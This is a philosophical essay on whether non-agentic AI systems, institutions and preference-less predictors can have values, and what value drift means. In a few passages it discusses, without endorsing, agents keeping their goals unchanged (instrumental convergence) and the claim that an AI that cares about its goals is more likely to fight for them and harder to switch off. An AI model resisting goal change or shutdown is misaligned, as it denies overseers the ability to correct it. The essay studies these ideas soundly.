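# Whether non-agentic AI systems and institutions have values, and what value drift means without preferences

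## Values, preferences, agents and drift

Value drift is a change in values that is a loss by some standard, as when a reformer comes to care mostly about holding office or a newspaper stops checking its stories. The term comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers ask whether an AI model will keep the values its makers tried to give it, and whether the people who use such models will keep theirs. Talk of value drift assumes that there are values to lose. Few people would doubt that a person has values, but it is disputable whether a court, a company or a model that may have no preferences does, and the answer depends largely on what having a value requires.

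A short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, brought these problems together, starting from immortality. In *Mati_Roy's Shortform*, Mati Roy wrote that being immortal means one day being a "Jupiter brain", a mind with the mass of a large planet. The reasoning was that a person's memories are part of who they are, so an immortal must keep storing them, and storage takes matter. Roy posted the same line on Twitter on 23 October 2021, so the forum thread most likely dates from about then.

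Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, replied that learning compresses memories, so an immortal need not keep an exact record of everything. He added that avoiding value drift was a separate problem, and that doing so might have serious downsides. Roy agreed that the two were separate, since a person could forget a whole life and still hold the same values, but he defended keeping one's values on two grounds. The first was instrumental. Someone who wants malaria gone, but expects to lose interest in it next year, can expect less work to be done against it, and so has a reason today to protect that interest. Writers on AI call the general form of this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, including keeping their goals unchanged. Roy's second ground was that most people would want to preserve their fundamental values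 for their own sake.

Nesov doubted both grounds. He answered that drift in individual people might not matter and might even be desirable, and that the case against drift is clear only for an agent in charge of the whole world. More basically, he argued that the idea of drift makes sense only where the idea of values does, and that looking for it elsewhere is like asking whether an apartment building has a data-integrity problem. He thought it plausible that some artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with at least roughly human breadth of ability) would lack anything that counts as a preference, and so would not be agents.

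In that last claim, Nesov moves from values to preferences without arguing that a system without preferences must also lack values. That may be true, but if so, people are speaking loosely when they ascribe values to courts and constitutions, since they don't suppose that a constitution wants anything.

Whether a system has values is a separate question from what would make a change in it drift rather than growth or mere difference. A man can be certain that his sister has values without knowing whether her new religion is drift. He can also plot how a chatbot's answers change from month to month without deciding whether those answers express opinions. But if a system has no values, no change in it is value drift, however bad the change may be for the people around it.

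### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides what its holder does. For example, a woman who prefers tea to coffee orders tea when the café has both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", and notes that in everyday speech the word can also mean giving something priority or simply choosing it. The difference matters for machines because, if preferring were only choosing, a coin-sorter that drops a coin into one tube rather than another would have preferences. If a preference is an evaluation, X must also be better than Y from somebody's point of view. The encyclopedia's formula also requires whoever holds the preference to be an agent, so a non-agentic system cannot have preferences in this sense.

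A value is something a system treats as worth having or doing. For example, honesty is a value of a shopkeeper who tells a customer that the cheaper drill will do. The phrase "treats as" is deliberately loose, because a stricter one would settle by definition whether a system must want something to value it.

A person can have a preference without a corresponding value, and can act on a preference that conflicts with a value she still holds. The tea-drinker prefers tea but does not think it worthy of anyone's loyalty, and she would feel no loss if she came to prefer coffee. Suppose she also values honesty, but tells friends who burnt the fish at dinner that it was delicious. She preferred a pleasant evening to telling the truth and acted on that preference, yet it would be odd to conclude that she does not value honesty. She may regret the lie on the way home, and she would not repeat it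 under oath.

The dinner guest's case shows that a value is not the same thing as whichever preference wins on a given occasion, but it does not show that a creature with no preferences could have values. A defender of preferences can reply that the guest also prefers, over the long run, to be a person who tells the truth, and that her value is this steadier preference, outweighed for one evening by a stronger one. The reply may be right about her, but whether it is right about everything that people credit with values is in dispute.

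### Agents, institutions and organisations

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects on outcomes it ranks. For example, a commuter who hears of a traffic jam takes a longer road because she expects it to get her home sooner, which she ranks above getting home later. A non-agentic system produces outputs without choosing them for their effects on the world. A pocket calculator shows 56 when someone enters 7 times 8, whatever the consequences for its owner. The distinction concerns only how a system produces its outputs, so a non-agentic system can still do a great deal of good or harm.

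*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from before 2025 on what existing models can teach about later ones, uses a demanding definition of an agent as a system that can privately plan for outcomes it wants and then act deliberately to bring them about. It gives humans and "some human collectives" as known examples. If some collectives meet this definition, then agency does not require a single brain, and a firm of modest intelligence may qualify even when a far more knowledgeable machine does not. The phrase leaves open which collectives qualify.

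People often use "institution" and "organisation" interchangeably, but the two can raise different problems. An institution is a lasting system of rules and roles. A court, for example, keeps its powers and much of its procedure even after all its current judges have retired. An organisation is a body of people that decides and acts under such rules, like a bakery company whose directors vote to open a second shop. A wheat market is an institution but hardly an organisation, because it has rules for buying and selling, but nobody meets to set the price that emerges. It is easier to attribute preferences to an organisation than to a market, since an organisation at least makes decisions.

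### When a change counts as drift

Suppose a doctor went into medicine to help the sick but, twenty years later, thinks mainly about her fees. By the standards of her younger self and her patients, her values have drifted. A colleague who once believed that patients should do as they are told, and now believes that they should decide for themselves, has changed at least as much, but few people would call that drift. Since the size of the change cannot explain the difference, calling a change drift must involve a judgement about better and worse.

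Researchers who measure "value drift" in language models can do without that judgement, because they use the term for change as such. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows models through post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Its questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Many of those prompts touch on values but ask only for facts, such as the current rate of immigration, so the researchers filtered them down to a set on which a model has to take a stance. For each topic they estimate the probability that the model takes a given stance, and compare two checkpoints, that is, saved versions of the model from different moments in training. The magnitude of drift is the later probability minus the earlier one:

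$$M = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $s$ the stance, and $t$ and $t'$ the earlier and later checkpoints. If the probability of a favourable stance on immigration rose from 0.40 to 0.55 (invented figures), the magnitude would be 0.15. A second quantity, drift time, is the share of the training steps between the checkpoints that pass before the probability reaches its highest or lowest point. If the probability peaks after 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.3. Both quantities measure movement clearly, but they would be the same for a model losing a prejudice as for one acquiring it.

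*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies the term instead to the simulated person that a model plays. The researchers assign each persona a position on some value, let the personas talk with one another, and place them on a five-point scale. A persona has drifted if its position over the whole history of conversations differs from its position in the first two. Few personas drifted. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1.9 per cent did under strict scoring and 0.8 per cent under lenient scoring; the highest rates, for Gemma-4-E4B, were 6.4 and 2.4 per cent. Even so, the spread of values across the simulated society differed from the one the researchers had intended. Stability after the first two conversations is therefore weak evidence that a population has the intended values. The two studies use the same term but track different possible holders of values, one a model as training alters it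 and the other a character as its conversations accumulate.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, argues that guarding against harmful drift requires a stance on which values are better. To avoid imposing one, it uses general signs of improvement in human values. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or it may be a broader value that explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Respect for a listener, for example, can explain when honesty should come before tact and when tact should come first. The paper allows improvement to be judged from the perspective of whoever holds the values or from that of a moral community. An AI system or institution that lacks a perspective of its own can be judged only from the community's, and it is not obvious that such a judgement would be about its own values.

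*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control over their own judgement when they use language models, includes a rubric for deciding whether a conversation has distorted a user's values. The rubric does not count it as distortion when a user thinks an argument through and feels that the new view is authentically theirs, because that is learning. It also excludes cases where a user finds words for a value they already held, or regrets an action only because it turned out badly, since neither shows a change in values. These exclusions are sensible, but the appeal to feeling is unreliable, because a skilfully manipulated person will also feel that the new view is their own. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for engineers who must decide which of a person's shifting moral preferences an AI should follow. It separates "legitimate" changes from "illegitimate"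 ones, and suggests that a preference has a stronger claim to be followed when the person has deliberated over all the information in front of them.

The rubric in *Who's in Charge?* also excludes users who change their position after correcting a factual mistake, since they have changed a belief rather than a value. We can usually tell the two apart in people by asking them, but it is harder with machines. In another note on the same LessWrong page, Roy wondered whether there is any meaningful sense in which a "cat classifier", a program that labels pictures as cats or not cats, values classifying cats even though it sometimes fails. Someone replied that if the program rejects a picture of a cat, we could test it by showing it a sharper picture of the same animal. A cat classifier that had made a mistake will probably now answer yes, while a dog classifier will still answer no, because better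 evidence changes beliefs but not values. Roy objected that outward behaviour alone can never settle the question, because a mind with rich human desires and hopelessly bad reasoning might also do nothing except say "cat".

### Four cases and three views

Four systems illustrate the disagreement. The simplest is a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. It behaves as though it wanted the room at 20. Suppose the sensor ages and reads two degrees too warm, so that the room settles at 18. Engineers call this drift and measure it against the true temperature, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat's values have changed.

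The next case is a chatbot, a language model trained to converse as a helpful and honest assistant. It can state its values fluently and give reasons for them, but it learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which people do the same, so this ability is poor evidence by itself that it has them. It is also unclear whether the values would belong to the trained model or to the character it presents.

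A pure predictor only takes in data and gives out probabilities, such as for tomorrow's rain or the next word of a sentence. It does not choose its forecasts for their effects. Training pushed it towards accuracy, which its makers value, but it does not follow that the predictor values accuracy too. Of the four, it is the clearest example of a capable system that is not an agent, at least if its makers built what they intended.

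The company differs from the other examples because it is made of people who have values of their own. A bakery chain whose founding documents commit it to fair wages, for example, makes plans, acts on them and continues to exist as its staff change. Some philosophers hold that such a body can be a group agent, an organisation that forms judgements and preferences distinct from those of its members. Others would say that "what the company values" is shorthand for what its directors want or what its rules require. If the chain stops paying fair wages while everyone in it still believes in them, it is unclear whose values, if anyone's, have drifted.

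Three views of what it takes to have values give different answers about non-agentic AI systems and institutions. According to the first, a system has values only if it has preferences, so a system that doesn't rank outcomes has no values. On the second, a system has a value to the extent that attributing the value to it accurately predicts its behaviour. The third allows for embodied values, which a thing serves because somebody designed it to, whether or not it wants anything.

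## The view that values require preferences

On one view, only systems with preferences have values. This view starts from the everyday thought that valuing something involves, among other things, putting it above something else and choosing accordingly when the two conflict. For example, we would doubt a man who says he values his health but has never given up a cigarette or an hour in bed for it. Similarly, if a system prefers no outcome to any other, honesty can never outweigh convenience for it, and it is hard to see what its valuing honesty would consist in.

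### Values as a consistent ranking

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, makes this idea precise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to calculate how much someone values each outcome from her preferences between gambles, which give each of several outcomes with some probability. Their result depends on four axioms, which the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski lists as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

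Suppose Ana prefers a hospital job to a school job and a school job to unemployment. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that she also prefers the hospital job to unemployment, and that the same holds for any such chain of preferences. Continuity means that she is indifferent between the school job for certain and some gamble between the hospital job and unemployment. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. Since she prefers the hospital job to the school job, she also prefers a coin toss between the hospital job and unemployment to a coin toss between the school job and unemployment.

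If Ana's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

$$U(G) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

Here $G$ is a gamble and $p_i$ is the probability of the outcome $x_i$. We can find Ana's utilities by asking her to compare certain outcomes with gambles. We assign unemployment a utility of 0 and the hospital job a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between the school job for certain and an 80 per cent chance of the hospital job, with unemployment otherwise, then the school job has a utility of 0.8. She should prefer the school job to a 70 per cent chance of the hospital job, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but on any scale the school job will lie four fifths of the way from unemployment to the hospital job.

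This derivation starts from preferences, and the utilities only describe them. Ana's value of 0.8 for the school job describes how she ranks it against gambles, so the number would be meaningless if she had no such rankings. Inferring preferences from a utility function is much less secure, since almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book on the foundations of decision theory, defends these requirements on preferences, which may seem too strict. For each axiom, it describes how someone who violates it could end up paying for something she could have kept for free. In one example, a dean has three contracts to offer. Suppose, with figures invented here, that contract A pays £40,000 for 8 hours of teaching a week, B pays £41,000 for 10 hours, and C pays £42,000 for 12 hours. A lecturer prefers the contract with less teaching unless the other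 pays over £1,500 more. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but she also prefers C to A because it pays £2,000 more.

She starts with A. The dean offers to swap A for C, and she agrees. He then offers to swap C for B, and she agrees because B has less teaching. Finally, he offers to swap B for A if she pays him £100, and she does. She is back with A and has £100 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers. After ten rounds she has lost £1,000.

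A lecturer who foresees the loss might refuse the first swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore requires that the victim know in advance which decisions she will face. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a sequence of offers to catch even someone who plans ahead, assuming that she stays rational, and expects to, at every decision she could reach by choosing rationally. The loss of money mostly illustrates what is wrong with the ranking. Whichever contract the lecturer holds, she would rather have another, so her preferences don't identify a contract to aim for.

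The money pump also needs a victim who would rather keep the £100. Someone who repeatedly feeds the same coins through a coin-sorter wastes its owner's electricity but doesn't exploit the machine, because the machine itself loses nothing. This supports the claim that values require preferences. Only something with preferences can do badly by its own standards, and a value that sets no such standard for its holder seems to belong to someone else.

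### Valuing as more than preferring

Decision theory takes Ana's ranking as given, whether it came from years of thought or from a craving. Some philosophers think this leaves out what is distinctive about values. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent even though he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that his scruples outweigh.

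Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth having but a celibate life is worth more, so he gives something up. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. Both have the desire, but only the first values what he desires. According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. These form his "valuational system", which yields his judgements about what to do, while his "motivational system" is whatever actually moves him. A person acts freely when the two systems agree and is at odds with himself when they don't.

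Watson holds that wanting is necessary for valuing but not sufficient. On his view, to value something is in part to want it in the right circumstances, so if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, we should conclude that he did not hold it.

Watson applies the same distinction to upbringing. Someone who grew up hearing that divorce is wicked may still be averse to it, and feel guilty, long after she has stopped seeing any reason to save her marriage. Watson denies that avoiding divorce is one of her values, even though she may express her aversion in moral language. We can similarly doubt that a chatbot's moral language shows that it has values, though the woman at least has her own judgement, which conflicts with her upbringing.

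*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson moves the problem from desires to values without solving it, because he gives no criteria for when such values are rational. A man might calmly put forward an absurd end as the point of his life. The objection matters less here than it would if we were asking whether the man's values deserve authority over his desires, because he has values even if they are absurd.

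Harry Frankfurt (2005), in the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right*, draws a similar line between wanting and caring. Someone may want to flick away a crumb, and be content to act on that want, without caring about it. She would not mind if the want vanished before she moved her finger. When she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it, at least until she has it. She will feel that she has lapsed if she neglects it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Mati Roy's campaigner against malaria, who acts now to protect an interest that he expects to lose, cares about malaria in this way.

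For Frankfurt, caring is a commitment to a desire, so it cannot exist without one. He also holds that things are important to a person only because of what that person cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, but only because the Greeks cared about their health. If this is right, a system that cared about nothing could still need electricity to keep running, but electricity would not be important to it.

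Watson had doubted an earlier version of this approach, in which a person identifies with a desire by having a higher-order desire for it to move him to act. Watson argued that a higher-order desire is just another desire, and that the person may not care which of his higher-order desires wins. In Watson's view, people usually start by judging what is worth doing, and their higher-order desires follow from those judgements. The two philosophers disagree about what turns wanting into valuing, but neither thinks that anything could value without wanting.

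Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that believing something is valuable is only one part of valuing it. The book restates the account in his 2010 essay "Valuing". A gardener who values an old pear tree believes that it is worth having, but she is also open to a range of emotions about it. She worries during a late frost and would grieve if a neighbour cut it down, and she regards that grief as fitting. She also treats facts about the tree as reasons to act, so she takes a dry week as a reason to water it.

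In the 3:AM interview *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, Scheffler explains that valuing is not simply a kind of desiring, so he supports the preference requirement less directly than Watson does. But he thinks there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last, and it would be strange to value a tree without preferring that it survive. His emphasis on emotion also makes his account harder for machines to satisfy. An AI system might rank the tree's survival above its destruction and act to protect it, but if nothing about the tree could distress the system, it would lack much of what the gardener has.

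These accounts help to explain why people attribute values to things that want nothing. The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) told a seminar in Oxford that values are abstractions from caring, and that we should always ask who cares about them. A stated value can become detached from the caring behind it, he said, as with Amazon's commitment to customer satisfaction, which he blames for dangerous or humiliating conditions for its workers. If he is right, a constitution's values are real, but they belong to the people who care about them.

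The more demanding accounts may exclude too much. Watson assumes that animals have no valuational system, and Frankfurt thinks that animals and small children simply follow their strongest impulse. Yet a toddler who cannot sleep without a particular cloth rabbit, and is inconsolable when it goes missing, seems to value the rabbit. A defender of the preference view can accept this. She can treat Watson, Frankfurt and Scheffler as describing how reflective adults value things, and claim only that both toddlers and adults must have preferences in order to value anything.

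### Whether AlphaGo cares about winning

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, shows how much the two standards can differ. It chooses moves by comparing how likely they are to lead to a win. Within the game, this closely resembles a coherent preference for winning, but few people think AlphaGo was pleased to win.

Anyone who thinks that AlphaGo doesn't really care about winning needs to explain what it lacks. A blog post at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, denies that AlphaGo wants to win and says that the code in neural networks only adds to or subtracts from numerical weights. That doesn't settle the question, because one could also describe a person's brain cells firing without mentioning wanting.

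*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a paper that builds on a late suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, offers a more interesting explanation. Homuncular theories explain a mind by its simpler, mind-like parts, called homunculi ("little people"). Dennett had long explained thinking this way, and the abstract extends the approach to wanting. It proposes that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler desires in the parts of whatever has them. Following Terrence Deacon, it traces the simplest desires to physical processes that are not yet desires. Two processes that would each run down on their own can restrain each other in a way that helps both last. Living things develop from such processes, and their parts actively work to maintain the whole, whereas most machines last only because their materials resist change.

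The abstract illustrates the difference by comparing a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit after it replaces an accountant, but a walking club's aims change when several bird lovers join, because those aims were only a compromise among what its members wanted. The abstract argues that a genuine mind is like the club because its parts make up its goals rather than merely serve them.

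Satisfying the club's goals is also harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a corporation's wish for profit, at least for a while, by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but fooling the club would mean fooling every member about something different. *Desire homuncularism* concludes that goals with many independent sources are more firmly connected to the real world. AlphaGo has a rich model of the game but only a "thin" goal, much like a thermostat's. The abstract suggests, more tentatively, that the same may be true of large language models.

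The comparison with the club is illuminating, but the argument about faking does not establish its conclusion. An engineer could make a thermostat very hard to fool by giving it six different sensors and having it act only when they agree. It would track the temperature better, but nobody would think that it cared about the temperature. The better argument is that the parts must have something at stake, but this depends on Deacon's much more speculative account of where purposes come from. A machine could meet the condition if its parts maintained themselves and one another in the right way, and the abstract does not claim that only living things can.

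### The thermostat and the predictor

The thermostat seems to rank 20 degrees above 18, because it turns on the heating at 18. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern choices between gambles, and it is hard to say whether the thermostat would prefer a certain 19 degrees or an even chance of 18 or 20. Nothing in the device bears on the answer, since it has only a rule that connects a reading to a switch. We can still write down a utility function that peaks at 20, but we would be choosing most of the numbers ourselves.

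The thermostat is even further from having values by the standards of Watson, Frankfurt and Scheffler. It does not judge that 20 degrees is worth having. A person who cared about staying warm would turn the dial back if someone lowered it to 15, but the thermostat does nothing to restore its old setting. When its sensor ages and the room settles at 18, the people in the room may feel that something has gone wrong, but the thermostat has not lost anything it values.

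A pure predictor is more sophisticated, and so more easily mistaken for a system with preferences. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, it ranks rain above dry weather only in likelihood. A bride may likewise think rain is more likely than sunshine on her wedding day and hope she is wrong. Producing more such rankings does not give the predictor a preference.

The predictor also doesn't behave as though it wanted to be accurate. A meteorologist who wants better forecasts asks for more rain gauges and is annoyed when a budget cut closes a weather station. A pure predictor makes the best forecast it can from whatever data it receives, and if half the data stop coming, it simply makes a worse one. On the view that values require preferences, accuracy is the meteorologist's value, and the predictor is a tool she uses to pursue it.

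### People with incoherent preferences

People's preferences can be circular, like the lecturer's, and they change with the wording of a question. People also often have no preference between unfamiliar options. Someone choosing between becoming a monk and becoming a deep-sea diver may prefer neither, without being indifferent. If having values meant satisfying the axioms, nobody would have any, although people are the clearest example we have of something with values.

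Part of the answer is that the axioms describe rational preferences, and a person with irrational preferences still has preferences. The money pump would work on the lecturer only if she preferred each contract to the one she was giving up.

Coherence also comes in degrees. The lecturer can't choose consistently among three similar contracts, but she would take any of them over unemployment, and unemployment over prison. Her ranking is coherent where most is at stake, and that is enough to give her values. Because she keeps changing her mind about the contracts, it is a small concession that there may be no fact about which one she values most.

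Another reply is to look at what people would prefer if they thought it over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled without violating any other condition of rationality. The man who can't choose between the monastery and the sea meets this requirement, but the lecturer doesn't, because her preferences form a circle that no additional preference can break. She has to give one up. If she compares the three contracts side by side, she will probably do so, perhaps deciding that £2,000 isn't worth four more hours of teaching a week. We can then identify her values with the ranking she settles on. Watson's calm moment is a similar idealisation, and he admits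 that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have coherent plans for their lives.

These replies defend the idea that people have values, but they raise two difficulties. If a rough and partial ranking is enough in people, then inconsistent choices don't show that a machine has no preferences. What matters is how inconsistent the choices are, which researchers have begun to test in language models. Idealisation may also fail to give a single answer. On another day the lecturer might have decided that four hours of teaching were too few to matter, and ended up with a different ranking. Neither difficulty counts against the claim that values require preferences. The lecturer still has a partly coherent ranking that reflection could improve, which a system that ranks nothing lacks.

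### Preferences and moral standing

Something has moral standing if we can wrong it. Kicking a cat wrongs the cat, whereas smashing a violin may wrong the violinist but not the violin. Plausibly, whatever we can wrong must have interests. Many philosophers think that interests depend on desires, so that things go well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. If both claims are true, a system without desires has no interests, and altering it cannot frustrate it. Retraining a weather predictor until it was useless might ruin farmers who relied on it, but it would not frustrate the predictor.

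A person's desire can be frustrated in this sense without her feeling it. Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths. Few of us would be indifferent just because we wouldn't be there to see it. People have desires about things beyond their own experience, so if interests follow desires, an event could be against someone's interests even if she never learnt of it.

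Altering a system that does have desires is a less clear case. Suppose a drug removed Ana's wish to work in a hospital. Afterwards she would feel no frustration, because the wish would be gone. But if she had cared about that work in Frankfurt's sense, she had also wanted to go on wanting it, and the drug would have frustrated that second desire. A drug that removed an idle urge to flick a crumb would frustrate no such desire. This suggests that value drift can be a loss to the one whose values change when it goes against a desire to keep them.

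*Desire homuncularism* connects the same point to the danger from AI. A system that really cares plausibly has interests and a rudimentary welfare, but it is also more likely to fight for its goals. A system that is indifferent to its goals is more like a tool, and people can switch it off more safely. If so, we would owe the indifferent system less and could also control it more easily.

The main rival view holds that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. Peter Singer is its best-known defender. In most animals sentience and desire go together, since a cat in pain also wants the pain to stop, but a machine might have one without the other. An AI system that pursued its goals tenaciously but felt nothing would have interests if interests depend only on desires, but not if they depend on feeling. A predictor that suffered while computing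 but had no preferences would have interests only if they depend on feeling.

The two views may be closer than this suggests, because desire itself may involve feeling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora's desire for tea leads her to make a cup, but she also feels it as an urge while she has to wait. A machine that only made the tea might have something less than a desire. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, takes a position neither side would fully accept, arguing that a capacity for welfare can confer moral standing, but that autonomy can too, even in a being whose life cannot go better or worse for it.

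If sentience matters in its own right, we might still be able to hurt a system that has no preferences. Changing it could not frustrate it, but we would need separate evidence that it feels nothing to conclude that we can't hurt it.

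## The view that values are read off behaviour

On the second view of what having values requires, a system has a value to the extent that assuming it does predicts what the system will do. People often work out each other's values from behaviour. If a neighbour spends his Saturdays mending other people's bicycles and won't take money for it, we conclude that he values being useful, and we expect him to agree to mend ours. The view holds that there is nothing more to his having that value than the success of such predictions. Since assuming a value can predict behaviour more or less well, having values is a matter of degree, and nothing in the view restricts them to living things.

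### The intentional stance

The view owes most to Daniel Dennett, who described several strategies for predicting what things do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up two of them. In the physical stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws directly predict its curved path, which a desire to reach the ground would not by itself explain. For a man running after a bus, the intentional stance is better. Nobody could calculate his path from the state of his muscles and nerves, but anyone who supposes he wants to catch the bus can guess that he will wave at the driver.

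The computer scientist John McCarthy applied similar reasoning to computers in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. He asked when a customer could properly complain that a booking program knows he wants a reservation to Boston and can give it to him, but won't. The complaint would at least be informative, since it rules out the explanations that the flight is full or that the program lost his request.

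Knowing exactly how a machine works may remove the need to mention its wants, but it doesn't show, as a sceptic may claim, that the machine has none. An ideal physicist could predict the man with the bicycles without mentioning his values either. McCarthy accepts that someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle simulate everything it will do without using the concept of belief. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and we usually can't observe the program's present state. Programmers also find faults by supposing that a program has a false belief and then looking for where it stores that belief.

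McCarthy held that concepts such as intention have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. He imagined two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because his knees were straight or because his weight was on the wrong ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that it was the knees. Their verdict can be rigorous within their shared theory of skiing, although nobody could restate it in terms of every particle on the slope. The claim that someone refused because she values honesty could be true in the same way.

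McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats, and he imagined one with exactly three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a machine could have beliefs without having love or hatred. But the ascription seems to add little in this case, since someone who knows that the device turns the heating on below 20 degrees learns almost nothing from hearing that it wants the room at 20. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because describing what it does and describing what it wants are about equally simple.

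### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis states directly how a system responds to each input. An agent hypothesis gives the system a goal and derives the actions that would achieve it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

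$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses taken together, and $M_d$ is its probability under the device hypotheses. For example, if $M_g$ were 0.03 and $M_d$ were 0.01, the system would be an agent with probability 0.75.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypotheses were tables that gave the triangle's next move based on what was in front of it and its last move. Their agent hypotheses assumed that the triangle was trying to reach a particular balloon and could make mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypotheses by over a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypotheses by over 900 to one. The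 odds also favoured the agent hypotheses when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though the route needed only 36, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

In another trial, the triangle moved towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Agent hypotheses with a fixed goal explained this worse than the device hypotheses, but those that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it much better than the device hypotheses. Something can therefore change goals and still have them, but only if the changes are rare. If the triangle picked a new balloon at every step, no observer could distinguish it from a triangle with no goal. On this view, values can drift only if they stay stable for long enough between changes to help predict behaviour.

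Under this approach, AlphaGo has a goal to a far greater extent than a thermostat does, whether or not winning could please it. Its policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, reacting only to the position on the board, much as a thermostat reacts to temperature. But a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas it is easy to say that the network wants to win.

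Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows and can compute. An engineer who has memorised the thermostat's wiring diagram may find it easier to describe the thermostat as a device, while her husband finds it easier to think of it as wanting a warm room. It would be strange if whether the thermostat has a value depended on which of them was observing it. A defender of the view can reply that the probability measures each observer's evidence, but must then explain what fact that evidence supports.

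### Whether the system would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose such a fact by defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They object that the Bayesian comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may attribute a purpose to a system whose behaviour fits one only by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug that a plumber chose, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price, although it is a further question whether the firm or only its managers would be adapting.

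The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, some of them icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time. An experimenter could then put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, it was going right to get the cheese. If it keeps going right, its earlier success was more like the rock's. The mouse must have a chance to learn of the change, because otherwise even a very hungry mouse would keep going right.

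The thermostat fails this test. If somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room further whenever the temperature drops, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They reach the same conclusion about most systems produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the finished system no longer adapts.

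On this view, much of a simple machine's purpose comes from its makers or its training, so the thermostat's "value" seems not to be its own. A chatbot is harder to classify because, even after training ends, its developers can tell it that a button which used to delete files now saves them. If it then presses the button when it has something to save, it has adapted without retraining. Researchers still use the definition in *Discovering Agents*. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of it called "functional agency", which concerns how a system would behave, not whether it experiences anything.

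### Measuring goal-directedness

The test of adaptation gives a yes or a no, which fits poorly with the idea that having values is a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also object that the result depends on how a modeller labels the variables. The same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram and not in another, even though both describe the same situation.

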